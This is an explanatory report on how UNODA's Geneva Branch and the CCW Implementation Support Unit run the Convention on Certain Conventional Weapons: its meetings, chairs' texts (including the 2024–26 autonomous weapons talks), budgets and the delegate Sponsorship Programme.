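# The UN disarmament office in Geneva as secretariat of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

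## The Convention and the office that serves it

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty on weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. It bans or restricts those that injure more severely than any military purpose requires, or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its membership has grown slowly. The UN Secretary-General counted 110 states in a message to the parties in November 2009 (United Nations, *Summary record of the 1st meeting*, 2010). *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), a booklet by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) for states thinking of joining, gives the figure as 118, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) puts it at 128 by November 2026.

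Since 2014 these states, which the treaty calls High Contracting Parties, have used the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human action. A few UN officials in Geneva serve as the CCW's secretariat. They arrange the talks, prepare the papers and advise the diplomats who chair the meetings, but they have no vote.

### A framework, its protocols and its meetings

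The main text of the CCW contains almost no rules about weapons. It covers scope, membership and amendment, and leaves the prohibitions to separate protocols. The five protocols deal with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps (a protocol the parties amended in 1996), incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state has to accept only two of them to join. In 2009 only 46 of the 110 parties had accepted all the protocols and the amended first article of the Convention. The parties can also add protocols on new weapons that worry them, which is why they took up autonomous weapons under the Convention.

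The parties to the Convention normally meet once a year. The parties to Amended Protocol II and Protocol V also hold their own annual conferences, as well as expert meetings. About every five years, a Review Conference assesses progress and decides on future work. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) of the 2025 Meeting scheduled four protocol meetings from 9 to 13 November 2026 and the Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November 2026.

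Discussion of autonomous weapons began in 2014 in informal expert meetings. In 2016 the Fifth Review Conference replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party despite its name. Under its 2023 mandate, the GGE met for ten days a year to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and to report to the Seventh Review Conference.

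All these bodies decide by consensus, which in practice means that nobody objects. The chair asks whether the meeting wishes to adopt a text and declares it adopted if no delegation objects. Between meetings, the parties can decide through a silence procedure, in which a written proposal passes unless a state objects by a deadline. They chose the chair of their 2025 Meeting this way.

Because the parties decide by consensus, a single state can block any decision, and the secretariat cannot override the objection. At the Seventh Review Conference, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The parties settled instead on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

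### Five roles behind one word

People in Geneva use the term "the secretariat" loosely. Strictly, the secretariat of a CCW meeting is the group of officials from UNODA's Geneva Branch who serve it. Nora Allgaier, as Secretary of the Meeting, and two colleagues served the one-day Meeting of November 2025. People easily confuse the secretariat in this strict sense with four other things.

The UN Secretary-General is the treaty's depositary, who keeps the original text, receives the documents by which states join, and notifies the other parties. This role gives the Secretary-General no authority over what the parties decide, but it does have a ceremonial side. In November 2009 the Director of the Geneva Branch opened the Meeting on the Secretary-General's behalf, then handed the chair to Senegal's ambassador, Babacar Carlos Mbaye. Confusingly, the Meeting also had its own "Secretary-General",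 Peter Kolarov, a Geneva Branch official whom the UN Secretary-General had nominated and the parties had confirmed.

UNODA as a whole is a department of the UN Secretariat led by a High Representative, Izumi Nakamitsu, and its work ranges from nuclear weapons to small arms. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) lists 73 approved regular-budget posts for the department in 2025. Its science, technology and international security unit advises the High Representative on autonomous weapons. That unit is not the CCW's secretariat either, though outsiders could easily mistake it for the secretariat.

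UNODA's Geneva Branch deals with the CCW day to day. It also helps to staff the Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small staff within the Branch, works specifically for the CCW. According to the ISU's *Rapport de l'Unité d'appui à l'application* (2025), the Branch provides the unit's financial, logistical, administrative and personnel services and handles liaison with the United Nations Office at Geneva.

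The United Nations Office at Geneva (UNOG) provides rooms, interpreters and translators, and its finance staff work with the ISU on the bills to the parties. It does not help shape a chair's text.

The Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference, which met in September 2026, shows the division of labour. A group of mainly Western states nominated a Swiss ambassador as chair in June, and the parties endorsed him by silence procedure. The draft agenda went out on 30 June, the parties discussed it informally on 8 July, and it became an official document two days later. On the opening morning, Uganda's ambassador, who had chaired the previous Meeting, presided over the election of the chair. The secretariat then played a video message from Nakamitsu, and the new chair took the parties through the agenda and the rules.

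The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a machine-made transcript, records that delegates had to send their speeches in advance for the interpreters and that the ISU would post a statement online only if the delegation submitted it. When Russia attached conditions to the participation of non-governmental organisations, the chair answered. The chair, a diplomat chosen by the states, rules on such matters, not the officials beside him.

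### How the support unit came about

Before 2009 the CCW had no secretariat unit of its own. Geneva Branch officials serviced its meetings, and the work had become more than they could handle. Australia told the November 2009 Meeting that the secretariat had given excellent support but "its capacity was already overstretched". Canada was at first reluctant to create a unit because money was short, but came to support one, arguing that the support budget had not kept pace with the number of protocols or the volume of work.

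The presiding officers of the Meeting and of the two protocol conferences jointly signed the proposal in 2008. The parties liked it but put off a decision for a year. On 26 October 2009 Mbaye, then chairperson-designate, submitted a draft decision, the United Nations' *Establishment of an implementation support unit* (2009). In the debate of 12 November, he argued that each protocol had its own legal regime and activities, and that running them all at once with existing resources was "virtually impossible". He said a permanent unit would give continuity and preserve institutional memory, as similar units had done for the landmine and biological weapons conventions.

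Most speakers agreed, but the United Nations' *Summary record of the 2nd meeting* (2011) and the record of that morning's session show some sharp doubts. Japan thought existing mechanisms already performed the tasks on the list, and asked what extra work required three full-time staff. Norway saw no need for a new mechanism for the time being. Mexico wanted a proper assessment of needs first, and a decision at the 2011 Review Conference. Russia supported the unit, provided it avoided excessive bureaucracy and stayed within established spending.

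India did not oppose the unit, but it also wanted a stronger Geneva Branch and proposed adding a phrase to that effect from the parties' 2008 report. The decision, as UN Geneva (2009) published it, establishes the ISU "while noting that the increased work" could benefit from a strengthened Geneva Branch, which is India's wording with one verb changed. The doubters could have blocked the decision but evidently chose not to. It appears in paragraphs 34 to 37 of the Meeting's final report, CCW/MSP/2009/5, which remain the unit's founding text.

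### What the parties asked it to do

UNODA's web page *CCW Implementation Support Unit* summarises the mandate and lists six tasks. The table splits the communications task in two because only one part of it depends on a request.

| Task | Does it need a request? |
|---|---|
| Give administrative support to, and prepare documents for, meetings of the parties to the CCW, Amended Protocol II and Protocol V | No |
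| Facilitate communications among the parties | No |
| Facilitate the parties' communications with international organisations | Yes |
| Act as focal point for information that the parties submit or receive | No |
| Support parties in implementing the CCW | Yes |
| Help to promote universalisation, meaning wider membership | No |
| Perform any other duty | Only if the parties mandate it |

Much of the unit's own account of its year is about servicing meetings. Its more technical work as focal point includes running the CCW's website and databases on the instructions of the annual Meetings. Parties submit national reports on how they carry out their obligations, and the unit puts these online once the state concerned has agreed. The unit can remind a government that a report is due, but nothing in UNODA's list of its tasks empowers it to judge whether the report is true or whether the state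 is complying with the treaty.

The unit helps states with implementation only on request, because implementation involves a state's own laws and armed forces. In its 2025 report, the unit offered training and advice on reporting to any party that asked. It can promote universalisation without being asked, but it often does so through the office-holders. In 2024–25 it drafted letters urging states to join Amended Protocol II and Protocol V, and the office-holders signed them.

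Only the parties can expand the unit's work under the last, seemingly open-ended task, and every decision to do so requires consensus.

The head of the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) reports to the annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties on how the unit operates. Australia had pressed for this kind of direct accountability in 2009. But the ISU's officers are also UN staff in a UN branch. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General appoints such staff, and they may not seek or receive instructions from any government. The parties therefore decide together what the unit is for, while the UN decides who works there and under what rules. A single ambassador who objects to a draft can complain to the chair or the Meeting but cannot instruct the drafter.

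### Two posts

In September 2025 the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) reported that it was fully staffed, with one fixed-term post at grade P-4 and one at P-3. The UN's professional grades run from P-1 to P-5, with two director grades (D-1 and D-2) above them. A P-3 post normally requires at least five years of relevant experience and a P-4 post at least seven. Both officials are therefore mid-career and rank well below the ambassadors they advise.

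The unit reported two posts in 2025, fewer than the three that Japan had queried in 2009. Two months after that report, three Geneva Branch officials served on the podium at the Meeting of November 2025, so at least one of them probably came from elsewhere in the Branch.

Meanwhile, the workload was growing. In its 2026 budget proposal, dated April 2025, UNODA planned for 46 three-hour CCW meetings, up from 36 in 2025. The programme that covers these meetings also covers several other treaties and the Conference on Disarmament. It was to keep its nine regular-budget posts, and UNODA expected the programme's posts paid for from other funds to rise from 18 to 20.

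### The units that sit outside the UN

The conventions banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions also have support units, but these are hosted by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), an independent foundation, rather than the UN. A table on GICHD's website shows that the centre also manages both units' trust funds but provides neither service for the CCW. It does manage sponsorship money for delegates under all three treaties.

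History probably explains the split. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munition bans outside the UN's own forums, whereas the CCW, as Brazil pointed out in 2009, came about under UN auspices. According to GICHD's *Report on the Functioning of the Implementation Support Unit* (2009), presented to the landmine convention's Second Review Conference, the convention's parties mandated GICHD in September 2001 to set up a unit and encouraged voluntary contributions. Two months later the centre's director and the president of the parties' meeting signed an agreement authorising the director to establish the unit inside the centre and finance it from a voluntary trust fund.

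Control of the two conventions' support units differs more in detail than in principle. The parties to the Convention on Cluster Munitions (CCM) approve a work plan and budget for their unit, as the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows. The unit also accounts for its trust fund in audited statements, and its *Five-year Workplan and Budget* (2026) sets the direction of its work for 2027 to 2031. The CCW's parties likewise approve cost estimates and receive an annual report, but their unit works inside a department whose priorities the whole UN membership sets.

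Staffing rules differ more. A unit at GICHD can hire on the centre's terms, while the CCW's unit must follow UN procedures for recruitment, contracts and spending. The UN procedures are slower, but the Charter protects the unit's officers against pressure from governments, a protection it does not give a foundation's employees.

It is harder to say which unit is more independent. A unit that relies on voluntary contributions has to keep its donors happy, while the CCW's unit is funded by annual contributions from all the parties and so is less exposed to pressure from any one of them. But every party to the landmine and cluster munition conventions has already accepted a ban, so their units can promote it without offending any member. The CCW's two officers serve states that still disagree about whether there should be a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The landmine and cluster munition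 units are also less separate from UNODA than their hosting suggests, because UNODA services those conventions' formal meetings too. Those conventions split between two institutions the work that UNODA does alone for the CCW.

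## What the secretariat does for a meeting and its chair

The Meeting of the High Contracting Parties on 12 November 2025 lasted only one day because the states had struggled to find a chair, but its papers still show most of what the secretariat does for any CCW meeting. The secretariat submitted the agenda eight weeks ahead, and the final report did not come out until 27 November.

### Finding a chair and getting the papers out

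The CCW chair rotates among the groups in which states coordinate their positions at the UN: the Non-Aligned Movement, the Western European and Others Group and the Eastern European Group. Each annual Meeting normally decides which group will supply the next chair. The 2024 Meeting, for example, gave the 2025 post to the Non-Aligned Movement. The group chooses an ambassador, and its coordinator sends the name to the ISU. The parties then endorse the choice, in writing before the meeting or when it opens. The ISU asks the groups for names and keeps track of which are missing, but it does not choose the candidate.

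It then briefs the new office-holder on the job and on how predecessors did it. According to the CCW Implementation Support Unit's *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2023), the unit also brought all that year's office-holders together at the start of the year for an overview of the activities ahead. The annual Meeting changes its chair every year, so the officials on the podium often know the routine better than the ambassador in the chair.

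The UN sets processing deadlines for official documents, and these can fall before a meeting has a chair. The agenda for the November 2025 Meeting is dated 17 September, a month before the Non-Aligned Movement nominated Uganda's ambassador to chair it. The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Provisional agenda* (2025) explains in a footnote that the Secretariat submitted the paper to meet the deadline, and that it follows a recommendation the parties made at their 2024 Meeting. When a meeting already has a chair-designate, the agenda goes out in that person's name, as it did for the Preparatory Committee of September 2026.

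The CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Provisional programme of work and annotations* (2025) set out a three-day schedule. It limited general statements to three minutes and set aside time for the Secretariat to present the Convention's finances and the state of national reporting. The parties then cut the Meeting to one day and dropped the general debate.

The ISU also sends delegations an aide-mémoire, a practical notice explaining how to register and attend. It sent the one for the November Meeting on 23 October, according to UNODA (2025). Delegations to the GGE's two sessions in 2026 had more warning, about five weeks for the March session and nine for the one that began on 31 August.

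The unit registers participants, compiles the attendance list and works with UNOG's conference staff to arrange side events. At the GGE's March 2026 session, these included a Stockholm research institute's briefing on military procurement and a launch by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

Much of this work is clerical, and in 2023 the CCW Implementation Support Unit had no full-time administrative post for it. The unit asked the parties for voluntary contributions towards one in *Issues related to the Implementation Support Unit* (2023), a spoken briefing to that year's Meeting. Some of the paperwork probably fell to officers who were also advising ambassadors on treaty language.

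### In the room

During a meeting, the ISU advises the chair on procedure and substance. At the Preparatory Committee, for instance, Russia asked that parties to the treaty speak before observers. The Swiss chair, elected that morning, replied that this was long-established practice. He limited each delegation to three rights of reply of two minutes each. The United Nations transcript does not include any private advice to him, but a new chair would normally get this kind of information from the officials beside him.

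The secretariat also advises on substance. In 2023 the unit, which described itself as the CCW's "substantive secretariat", helped the GGE's chair analyse states' proposals. At his request, it also compiled the definitions of autonomous weapons that states had put forward over the years. It helped the chair of that year's annual Meeting consult states on the GGE's next mandate, which was set for 2024 to 2026.

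The ISU also sets up bilateral meetings and organises informal consultations, in which delegations try out compromises. It formats and circulates the states' own papers, and for the 2025 Meeting it asked for them in Word format at least a week ahead so that it had time to do this.

Of the nineteen working papers submitted, fifteen circulated in English only and two, from Venezuela and Cuba, in Spanish only. A delegate who read only French could follow the agenda but could not read these seventeen papers.

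### The final report and the follow-up

Work on the final report starts before the meeting. In 2025 a first draft was circulated on 7 November, five days before the Meeting, and a revised one on 11 November. The parties adopted that revision the next day. The draft described decisions in the past tense before the parties had taken them, so governments could check the wording of what they were about to agree to. The version issued on 27 November "without formal editing" is the adopted text under a new document number.

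The ISU submits the texts of the main documents, which appear in all the UN's official languages on the meeting's web page and in the UN's document system. It also maintains the web page, helps to close the year's accounts, and reports what each meeting actually cost against the estimate.

The CCW Implementation Support Unit can continue to support a chair in New York after a meeting. After the 2024 Meeting, it helped the chair draft a resolution on the CCW for the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and consult other states on it.

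### Who answers for which document

A CCW meeting produces many papers that look much alike, with the same UN heading and similar reference numbers, but their political weight varies a good deal depending on who supports them.

| Kind of document | Who answers for it | Examples from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat paper | The officials, who report to the parties | Cost estimates; the ISU's annual report |
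| Chair's paper | The chair | Rolling text; summary of a GGE session; draft final report |
| Working paper | The state or group of states that submits it | Russia's paper to the 2025 Meeting; Egypt's to the GGE in 2026 |

A document's reference number does not always show its status. The list of GGE documents published by UNODA (2026) includes the chair's summary of the March session among the working papers, next to papers by Egypt, Türkiye and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an observer whose paper commits no government. A final report is the chair's proposal until the meeting adopts it, when it becomes the report of all the parties.

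The ISU may do much of the work on a paper that goes out under the chair's name alone. Someone has to decide which objections a draft will accommodate, and a UN official who did so openly would be taking sides between the states the official serves. States can lobby, criticise or thank a chair without calling the UN's neutrality into question. If the draft fails, the failure is the chair's, and the ISU can work for the next chair without having lost anyone's trust.

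The 2023 compilation of definitions was less risky for the unit, which collected what states had already said and described the result as non-exhaustive. Proposing a single definition for everyone was the chair's job.

### The autonomous weapons talks of 2024 to 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, chaired the GGE throughout its first three-year mandate. The Group met formally for 30 days, in two sessions a year. During the second session of 2024, he proposed that it work from a rolling text, which he would revise as the talks went on.

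The text drew together states' proposals and had five "boxes": a working description of the weapons, the application of international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war), prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and responsibility and accountability. Robert in den Bosch told diplomats in New York in 2025 that it was his "best guess" at what the elements of a future instrument could look like (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

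He revised it often. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025), a list kept by a group that monitors disarmament talks, includes a version from November 2024 and a full update from 12 May 2025. It also includes partial revisions made mid-session on 5 and 6 March and 3 and 4 September 2025. Further versions followed in December 2025 and June 2026.

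The ISU reported that in 2025 it helped the chair prepare the agenda, the programme and working papers, advised him during both sessions and organised many informal consultations. At his request, it also helped with the substance and logistics of four informal consultations between the sessions.

Another consultation was held online for observers on 28 January 2026. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns Over Elements*, the chair presented changes his team had made to the text, including replacing "user" with "operator" and removing a passage that defined "lethal".

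On 6 March 2026 delegations raised concerns about the final report, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript. Russia wanted the full draft by the beginning of June, because several ministries would have to study it and the summer holidays were coming. Pakistan's delegate recalled that the 2023 GGE had sat until one or two in the morning and "ended up deleting almost everything". The ISU had also helped to draft the 2023 report. The chair promised enough time and more informal consultations than before. A new rolling text came out on 5 June and the draft report on 7 July, a month later than Russia had asked.

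On the morning of Thursday 3 September, when the Group had a day and a half left, the secretariat emailed delegations a revised draft. The chair said it did so "on my behalf", according to the transcript of that day's session, which is also part of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He then explained the changes to delegations and defended them as his own.

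The chair had deleted one paragraph from the draft. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because the word sounded like treaty language, and he thought the softer "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but did not reject the draft. Delegations would probably not have accepted such a cut from a UN official.

The chair moved the most sensitive passage, four paragraphs that dealt partly with the role of the human, to an informal session that evening. The Group held no formal session on the morning of Friday, 4 September, and adopted its report by consensus that day. Much of the final bargaining therefore took place off the record. Austria told the Preparatory Committee the following week that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had been removed.

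In March the chair was not planning to include recommendations, but the adopted report contains two: that the Review Conference endorse the agreed elements, and that it decide by consensus how the Group's work might continue.

The public documents list the ISU's tasks but do not attribute individual sentences, so they do not show how much of the text the unit wrote. Its 2023 report states that the unit supported the chair in drafting that year's final report. Its 2025 report mentions help with working papers but does not name the rolling text.

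The chair thanked his own team, the ISU, UNODA and the Friends of the Chair separately when he presented the outcome to the Preparatory Committee, according to the United Nations transcript. The Friends were delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland who gathered views for him. A sentence in the text could have come from any of these people, or from a delegation that suggested it informally.

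On 3 September Switzerland thanked the chair and "your team at the ISU", according to a machine-made transcript. That wording would make the unit part of the chair's team, but the Swiss delegate may equally have said "and" instead of "at", so the remark is weak evidence of authorship.

The ISU's knowledge would have been most useful where the draft borrowed language that the parties had already accepted. The chair said he had aligned one new paragraph with the Convention's preamble and another with the GGE's 2023 report. ISU officials look after the treaty's documents all year, so they are well placed to find such wording, though a careful Dutch diplomat could also have found it.

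### Reports, reminders and letters

Between meetings, the ISU manages the national annual reports. Every party should report on its compliance with the Convention, and parties to Amended Protocol II or Protocol V should also report on those protocols. The ISU reminds parties to report, and its 2023 figures show how effective these reminders are.

| Report | Parties that reported in 2022 | Parties that had reported by 15 September 2023 |
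|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the Convention | 58 (46%) | 55 (43%) |
| Amended Protocol II | 64 (60%) | 52 (49%) |
| Protocol V | 54 (55%) | 46 (47%) |

The drop may be partly due to timing, since the 2023 count stops in mid-September and the 2022 count may cover the whole year. Even so, fewer than half the parties filed a compliance report in either year. The ISU can make reporting easier, but a government can ignore its letters with little consequence.

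The unit also tries to persuade more states to join. In 2023 it prepared letters to non-members, which the UN Secretary-General signed. In letters they signed in 2024–25, office-holders argued that joining the two protocols would help to reopen schools, hospitals and markets and allow displaced people to return.

The secretariat's officers accompanied office-holders to meetings with governments in 2023, and they regularly brief diplomats who are new to disarmament in Geneva. This work has not visibly increased membership lately. The CCW already had its current 128 parties when in den Bosch spoke in New York in 2025.

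## Who pays for the meetings and for delegates to attend

The 128 parties to the CCW pay for its meetings and the ISU through yearly contributions billed by the UN. Two smaller funds depend on donations. The Working Capital Fund covers the ISU's costs when contributions arrive late, and the Sponsorship Programme pays for delegates, mainly from poorer states, to attend meetings in Geneva.

### How an estimate becomes a bill

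Most of the billing rules come from eighteen financial measures that the parties adopted at their November 2017 Meeting and that appear in its final report. The secretariat estimates the cost of each meeting's rooms, interpretation, translation and equipment, adds the cost of the ISU, and sends the estimates to the parties at least ten days before the Meeting that is to adopt them. Each party's share follows the scale that UN members use to divide the UN's budget, adjusted for the CCW's different membership. No state pays less than $100, because collecting a smaller sum would cost more than it brought in.

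A party to the Convention owes its share of the meeting costs whether or not it attends. A state outside the treaty pays only for the meetings it attends and is billed afterwards. If a year's meetings cost less than the parties paid, the parties receive the difference as a credit on a later bill.

After the invoices go out, the ISU presses late payers formally and informally, but it has little leverage over them. The 2017 measures only encourage a party that is two full years behind to seek help from UNOG's finance service and to tell the chair. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a state that far behind can lose its vote.

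Late payment can stop a meeting because the full budget has to be in the account 90 days beforehand, which is mid-August for a meeting in mid-November. If the money is not there, the chair can, with the parties' approval, shorten the meeting, make some sessions informal or cut back on interpretation to avoid postponing or cancelling it. The same contributions pay the salaries of the ISU's two officials, who have fixed-term posts, so a shortfall can also leave a post vacant.

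### The shortages of 2017 to 2019

The new GGE on autonomous weapons ran into this problem at once. The Fifth Review Conference had given it ten days in 2017, split between two sessions. The first would be in April if the money was in place by 1 March, and otherwise in August, and the second would be in November. The Group met only in November, losing half its time. The 2017 Meeting's final report gives no reason, but the condition attached to the April dates makes unpaid contributions by far the most likely one. For 2018 the parties again set alternative dates, with an April session only if the money arrived by 1 February.

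The effect on staff is less clear. The ISU had a head and at least one other officer at the November 2017 Meeting, but the parties were worried enough to ask the next chair for further ways to improve "the stability of the Secretariat's support". Two years later they created the Working Capital Fund to give the ISU cash during the year. They would hardly have done so if the unit's pay had been secure, though this does not prove that a post fell vacant.

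### What the Sixth Review Conference changed

Under the 2017 measures, the parties adopted a budget for the coming year and a preliminary one for the year after. In December 2021 the Sixth Review Conference replaced this arrangement with a five-year budget running through 2026. The UN can therefore send bills early. By mid-September 2025 the CCW Implementation Support Unit was working on the invoices for 2026, two months before the parties adopted that year's estimates.

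The Conference's financial measures also add a 5 per cent contingency to the estimates, so that meetings can go ahead even if a few bills are unpaid. According to the UN's *Overview of financial situation* (2023), the ISU's presentation to the parties, this margin allowed every meeting in 2023 to take place. The annual Meeting that November was not fully funded until October, and the unit warned that another year of late payment would probably force cuts to meetings at the end of 2024.

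According to the same presentation, when the UN closed the accounts for 2018 to 2022, it found that parties had overpaid by $2.1 million, about a year and a half's worth of contributions. Other bills worth about $257,000 were still unpaid at the time. The parties as a whole had therefore paid more than the meetings cost, perhaps partly because the pandemic had disrupted the meetings. The shortages seem to have come more from late payments, and from some states not paying at all, than from estimates that were too low.

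A budget that covers a longer period cannot solve the problem of unpaid contributions. The United Nations final report of the November 2025 Meeting still makes every 2026 meeting "subject to available resources" and repeats an appeal to all parties to pay what they owe.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The UN billed the parties $1,362,200 for 2025, the same total as in 2023. By 31 August 2025 they had paid 91.4 per cent, leaving $117,469 outstanding. They also owed $169,049 from earlier years. Such arrears were about $173,000 in October 2023, so the ISU's reminders had done little to reduce them.

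If the 5 per cent contingency applies to the whole bill, it came to about $65,000 in 2025. The gap at the end of August was nearly twice that, and the 90-day deadline for the November meetings had already passed. The Working Capital Fund was meant to cover the rest. It held $407,504 when the ISU wrote its 2025 report, up from $227,221 in October 2023, when the target was $562,800. Only Spain had contributed in the year before October 2023, giving $32,000. The ISU had suggested that parties give some of their credits to the fund, which may explain part of the later rise.

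The secretariat published three cost estimates for 2026. The UN's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) covers the ISU's staff and the November conference. The UN's *Estimated Costs Preparatory Committee meeting for the 2026 Seventh Review Conference* (2025) covers the September meeting, and a third estimate covers the conference on Amended Protocol II.

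| Item in 2026 | Length | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ISU staff | Whole year | $620,900 |
| Seventh Review Conference | 5 days | $299,100 |
| Preparatory Committee | 3 days | $99,400 |
| Amended Protocol II conference | 1 day | $88,400 |

Staff costs are more than twice those of the Review Conference and equal 46 per cent of everything the UN billed for 2025. At its 2025 level, the Working Capital Fund could have paid the staff for almost eight months. The one-day conference costs nearly as much as the three-day committee, which suggests that cutting meeting days saves relatively little. Some costs, such as translating documents, probably depend little on how long delegates meet.

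The five-year budget expired at the end of 2026, which may be why the chair of the Preparatory Committee said that the item on finance "seems to interest many delegations", according to the UN transcript. The parties agreed in November to keep discussing autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), so they will have more meetings to pay for.

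### How the Sponsorship Programme works

Contributions cover the cost of the meetings but not delegates' travel to Geneva. The Third Review Conference created the Sponsorship Programme on 15 November 2006 to pay for this travel. The programme aimed to improve compliance with the CCW, attract new members and help parties consult each other.

The UN's *Draft Decision on the establishment of a Sponsorship Programme* (2006) gave first priority to parties to the treaty, especially the least developed countries and parties with few resources that suffered from mines or other explosives left behind by war. The programme could then invite states that had signed but not ratified the treaty, or had not joined at all, with preference for the least developed countries, states on the way to joining, and states already working to apply the rules. It could also pay for scholars and for experts with field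 experience.

A Steering Committee of donor states and UNODA chooses which delegates receive funding. GICHD manages the money and travel without charging the donors. The ISU calls for candidates, consults donors, office-holders and regional coordinators about them, and briefs the sponsored delegates when they arrive. The three regional groups and China, which belongs to none of them, can send observers to the committee, and any party may ask to present its case.

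The committee's guidelines, as amended in 2008 and reproduced in UNODA's *Sponsorship Programme*, allow only modest spending. The programme pays for the cheapest suitable economy-class return flight, visa fees, and a hotel from the night before the meeting to the night after it. It allows 35 Swiss francs for lunch, 50 for dinner and 70 for airport transfers. Delegates pay for telephone calls, minibar and laundry. UNODA also requires each candidate to make a national statement, for instance on their country's progress towards ratification.

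Since 2018 the committee has chosen delegates for a year at a time. For 2025 it invited applications on 16 December 2024, closed them on 20 January and decided four days later. It later added more states at the coordinator's suggestion. In 2022 and 2023 governments had only about two weeks to apply, which left small foreign ministries little time to find an expert and get approval.

### Who came

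The committee's reports for three periods, the UN's *Report of the CCW Sponsorship Programme* (2022), the UN's *Report of the Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) Sponsorship Programme* (2023) and the UN's *Rapport sur le Programme de parrainage* (2025), list one delegate per state at these sessions of the GGE:

| GGE session | Delegates | States |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 3 | El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Venezuela |
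| March 2023 | 10 | Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico, Niger, Peru, Philippines, South Africa, Togo, Tunisia |
| May 2023 | 6 | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Madagascar, Mexico, Peru, Philippines |
| March 2025 | 16 | Angola, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bangladesh, Cameroon, Cuba, Guyana, Iran, Lebanon, Mauritania, Mozambique, Nepal, Pakistan, Sierra Leone, Suriname, Ukraine |
| September 2025 | 6 | Colombia, Gambia, Lesotho, Mexico, Peru, Venezuela |

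Fewer sponsored delegates attended other CCW meetings. Seven states had a sponsored delegate at the annual Meeting in 2022, but only Côte d'Ivoire and Guatemala had one in 2024. In 2022 the programme also paid for experts on mines and explosive remnants from the Philippines, Niger, the African Union and a South-East Asian mine action centre.

In 2023 the programme spent only 40,328 francs on sixteen trips to the GGE, or about 2,500 francs each. But it has been drawing down its fund. The fund held 129,311 francs at the end of 2021, a year in which it paid for no travel, and 50,975 francs on 17 September 2025.

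| Year | Donors | Received (francs) | Spent (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | China, Slovenia | 12,984 | 36,521 |
| 2023, to 13 September | Australia, Slovenia | 19,942 | 40,328 |
| 2025, to 17 September | Australia, Philippines | 21,185 | 53,611 |

Australia gave 13,058 francs in 2025, enough to pay for about five delegates at the 2023 price. If income and spending stay at their 2025 levels, the fund will run out of money within about two years. The committee's coordinator wrote to the parties in May 2025 to ask for money, and the annual Meeting also appealed for it in November.

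### Does sponsorship widen participation?

Up to a point, yes. The programme filled 41 places at these five sessions with delegates from 33 different states, and the March 2025 group was both larger and more varied than the earlier ones. In that year the ISU had made a particular effort to reach non-members and under-represented regions. Two of the sixteen states, Armenia and Azerbaijan, were still outside the treaty when they attended the November Meeting as observers. (Under the 2017 rules, a non-party that attends owes a contribution of at least $100, so a free flight could in principle lead to a bill.)

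The programme has followed its order of priority less closely. Only eleven of the 41 places went to states on the UN's list of least developed countries, with none in July 2022, three in 2023 and eight in 2025. Mexico and Peru, which are much richer, each had three. The committee can choose only from those who apply, and a least developed country may have nobody to spare for a week of talks on military technology.

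Sponsoring a delegate does not always bring in a country that would otherwise be absent. Mexico and Peru attended the 2017 and 2025 annual Meetings, and both have diplomats in Geneva. For them, sponsorship probably pays for an expert from the capital to join the local diplomat, which is useful in a technical negotiation.

It is also doubtful whether sponsored states keep attending. Eight of the sixteen states sponsored in March 2025 are missing from the attendance list of that November's Meeting: Angola, Guyana, Iran, Lebanon, Mauritania, Mozambique, Nepal and Suriname. This is a harsh test of continued attendance, because a one-day meeting with no general debate gave them little reason to travel. Still, 43 of the 128 parties were also absent, many more than a fund of this size could sponsor.

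Sponsored delegates can also attend lunch-hour or similar briefings, where newcomers can learn about the issues under debate before they have to take part.

The ISU held one on 5 March 2025 and another on 2 September, and the GGE's chair explained the state of the talks.

### Do the donors choose who comes?

Formally, the donors on the committee and UNODA decide together which delegates to sponsor. A donor could use its seat to favour friendly governments, and a few more sympathetic delegations would help it in talks that run on consensus.

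The lists of sponsored delegates do not look like the work of such a donor. Australia and the Philippines were the only contributors in the 2024–25 reporting period, when the programme paid for delegates from Cuba, Iran and Venezuela as well as Ukraine. The Philippines had itself received two places in 2023, so a beneficiary can later become a donor. The coordinator need not come from a country that donated that year. A Bulgarian held the post in 2022 and 2023, and a Pakistani diplomat held it in 2025. Pakistan also received a place in March 2025, though the whole committee had to approve the list.

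This evidence is incomplete because the committee names the states it accepts but not those it turns down, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar applicants alike. Publishing the refusals might embarrass some governments, but a count of applications by region would avoid that and partly answer the objection.

### The European Union's projects

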